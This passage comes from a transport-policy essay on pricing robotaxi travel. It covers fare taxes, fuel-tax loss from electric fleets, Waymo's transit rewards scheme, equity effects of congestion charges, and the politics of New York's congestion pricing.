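Most existing charges on robotaxis are set per ride or as a percentage of the fare. In 2019, San Francisco voters approved Proposition D, which taxes ride-hailing and driverless-taxi fares at 3.25% for private rides and 1.5% for shared ones. Sharing a $20 ride would save 35 cents in tax, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to share. New York's $1.50 fee would presumably apply to robotaxis if the state allowed them to carry passengers. Cook and colleagues cite an argument that the taxi and ride-hailing fees are too low, since one such trip probably adds as much congestion as a trip by private car.

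Robotaxis also avoid some older charges. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, Abdelhalim, who analysed Waymo's California filings, points out that the main American fleets are electric and pay no fuel tax. Waymo's cars drove 66.7 million miles in commercial service in California in 2025, or about 46,700 miles for each of the 1,429 cars it had there that August. That is roughly four times what an average driver covers. The cars also spent 3.5 million hours between dropping off one passenger and picking up the next, and Abdelhalim argues that cities earn no parking revenue from that time.

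The U.S. House transportation committee has proposed an annual registration fee on electric vehicles. It would recover some money for roads, but the fee would be the same for a robotaxi driven 46,700 miles as for a household car driven a quarter as far. Restoring the fuel tax would not reduce congestion much either. Even a tax of 60 cents a gallon is only 2 cents a mile for a car that gets 30 miles to the gallon, about a ninth of the average external cost per mile.

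In New York, Waymo's permit to test with a driver on board expired in March 2026, according to Open Plans. A state bill, S344/A4910, would legalise driverless AVs statewide and let New York City set its own robotaxi rules. Open Plans wants AV companies to show first that their cars would make the city more livable.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a permit for driverless passenger services, and a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. Local government can therefore influence whether a service starts, but these rules do not charge for the miles it drives. London, Stockholm and Milan charge vehicles to enter the centre, though they designed these charges for human drivers.

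### Waymo's transit rewards

Waymo announced its own scheme in *Introducing transit rewards* (22 September 2026). Bay Area riders who use a linked Visa card for a Waymo ride and for public transit within two hours of each other receive $2.85 in credit, the price of a San Francisco bus fare. The scheme covers the 27 transit agencies that accept contactless cards, and Waymo opened it to employees before the public. The company is also leasing 40 parking spaces at Caltrain commuter rail stations so that cars can wait there for passengers. It says that over half of its riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix use public transit.

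Local advocates doubt that Waymo's credit will help transit much. *Advocates Skeptical About Waymo's 'Transit Rewards' Program* (Rudick, 2026) quotes Cyrus Hall, who suspects that Waymo wants to give politicians an excuse not to improve buses and trains. Hall says a ride to the station costs $15 to $20, so the credit would cover 14% to 19% of the fare. Adina Levin of the advocacy group Seamless Bay Area objects that ride-hailing costs far more than transit and causes congestion, but she accepts that it can help outside city centres, where buses are infrequent and stop running early.

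The credit can be spent only on Waymo, and the announced terms do not require the ride to start or end at a station. Someone who takes a bus to dinner and a Waymo home would qualify, even if they used to take the bus both ways. Whether the scheme adds traffic depends on what the ride replaces. A 3-mile ride to a station takes nearly 6 miles of driving at the third quarter's rate. That is worthwhile if the passenger would otherwise have driven 30 miles to work, but it is all additional traffic if they would have cycled or caught the bus to the same train. The parking spaces are more clearly useful because they reduce the need to circle, though there are only 40 for a fleet that Bloomberg puts at more than 1,200 cars in the area.

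### Fairness to low-income drivers

A $9 charge is a larger burden for a cleaner than for a lawyer, and the cleaner's time savings may be worth less in money. Resources' *We need to know more about who benefits* notes that Manhattan's drivers include lower-income workers with few alternatives, and that the effect on everyone else depends on how the government spends the revenue. *Evaluating congestion pricing schemes using agent-based passenger and freight microsimulation* (2023) reports that research is divided on whether such charges hurt poorer people more, and theory cannot settle the question. In New York, Cook and colleagues found that trips to the charging zone sped up by a similar amount from neighbourhoods at every income level. Low-income drivers can also get half off after their first ten trips in a month.

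Returning the revenue to travellers greatly reduces the burden of road charges. *Fuel tax loss in a world of electric mobility* (2024) simulates a congestion charge that costs the travellers of one metropolitan region €191 million a year in welfare and raises €784 million. The government could compensate all of them and still have €593 million. The average American household in Taiebat and colleagues' data drives 16,254 miles a year and would pay $975 at Chicago's rate of 6 cents a mile. If the government shared the money equally, a household that drove half as far would pay about $488 and get $975 back. Poorer households drive much less than richer ones on average, so equal payments would tend to favour them.

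Even when people gain on average, some are left worse off, such as a low-paid worker with a long drive and no bus. *Market Design for Tradable Mobility Credits* (2021) found in simulations that a toll increases inequality if the government keeps the revenue, and that even an equal rebate may not protect everyone. Some people are also worse off under the alternative it examines, in which everyone receives the same number of driving credits and people who drive less can sell theirs.

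A fee on all cars would also charge people who drive conventional cars. They get none of the comfort that causes the extra travel, though they would benefit from lighter traffic. A fee on AVs alone would better target the source of the extra travel, but it would discourage people from switching to cars that may crash less and use the road more efficiently.

### Acting too early, or at the wrong level of government

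Limits on robotaxis today would hardly change traffic because the fleets are still small, and they could slow the spread of a service with far fewer crashes per mile. Forecasts range from less driving to 60% more, so a strict cap based on them would be hard to justify.

This objection applies less to a charge based on external cost, which does not depend on a forecast. The right charge falls if AVs smooth out traffic and add few miles, and rises if they fill the roads. Delaying a charge also has drawbacks. Households that have bought AVs and moved further out will have more to lose from it, and the laboratory groups in Denant-Boemont and Hammiche's experiment did not recover their losses when road space shrank again. However, Stockholm's experience suggests that initial opposition to a charge can fade once people see the results.

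A city that wants to act may lack the power. In California, the state regulator decides where robotaxis can carry passengers, and San Diego's transit agency unsuccessfully opposed Waymo's expansion. New York's congestion charge took decades to win approval from other levels of government. William Vickrey first proposed pricing Manhattan's roads in the 1950s. Congress blocked a plan in 1977, and another failed in the state Assembly in 2008. The state authorised the present charge in 2019, paused it in June 2024 and revived it that November at $9 instead of the planned $15. The federal government then tried to end it, and a court order in May 2025 kept it running while the case continued.
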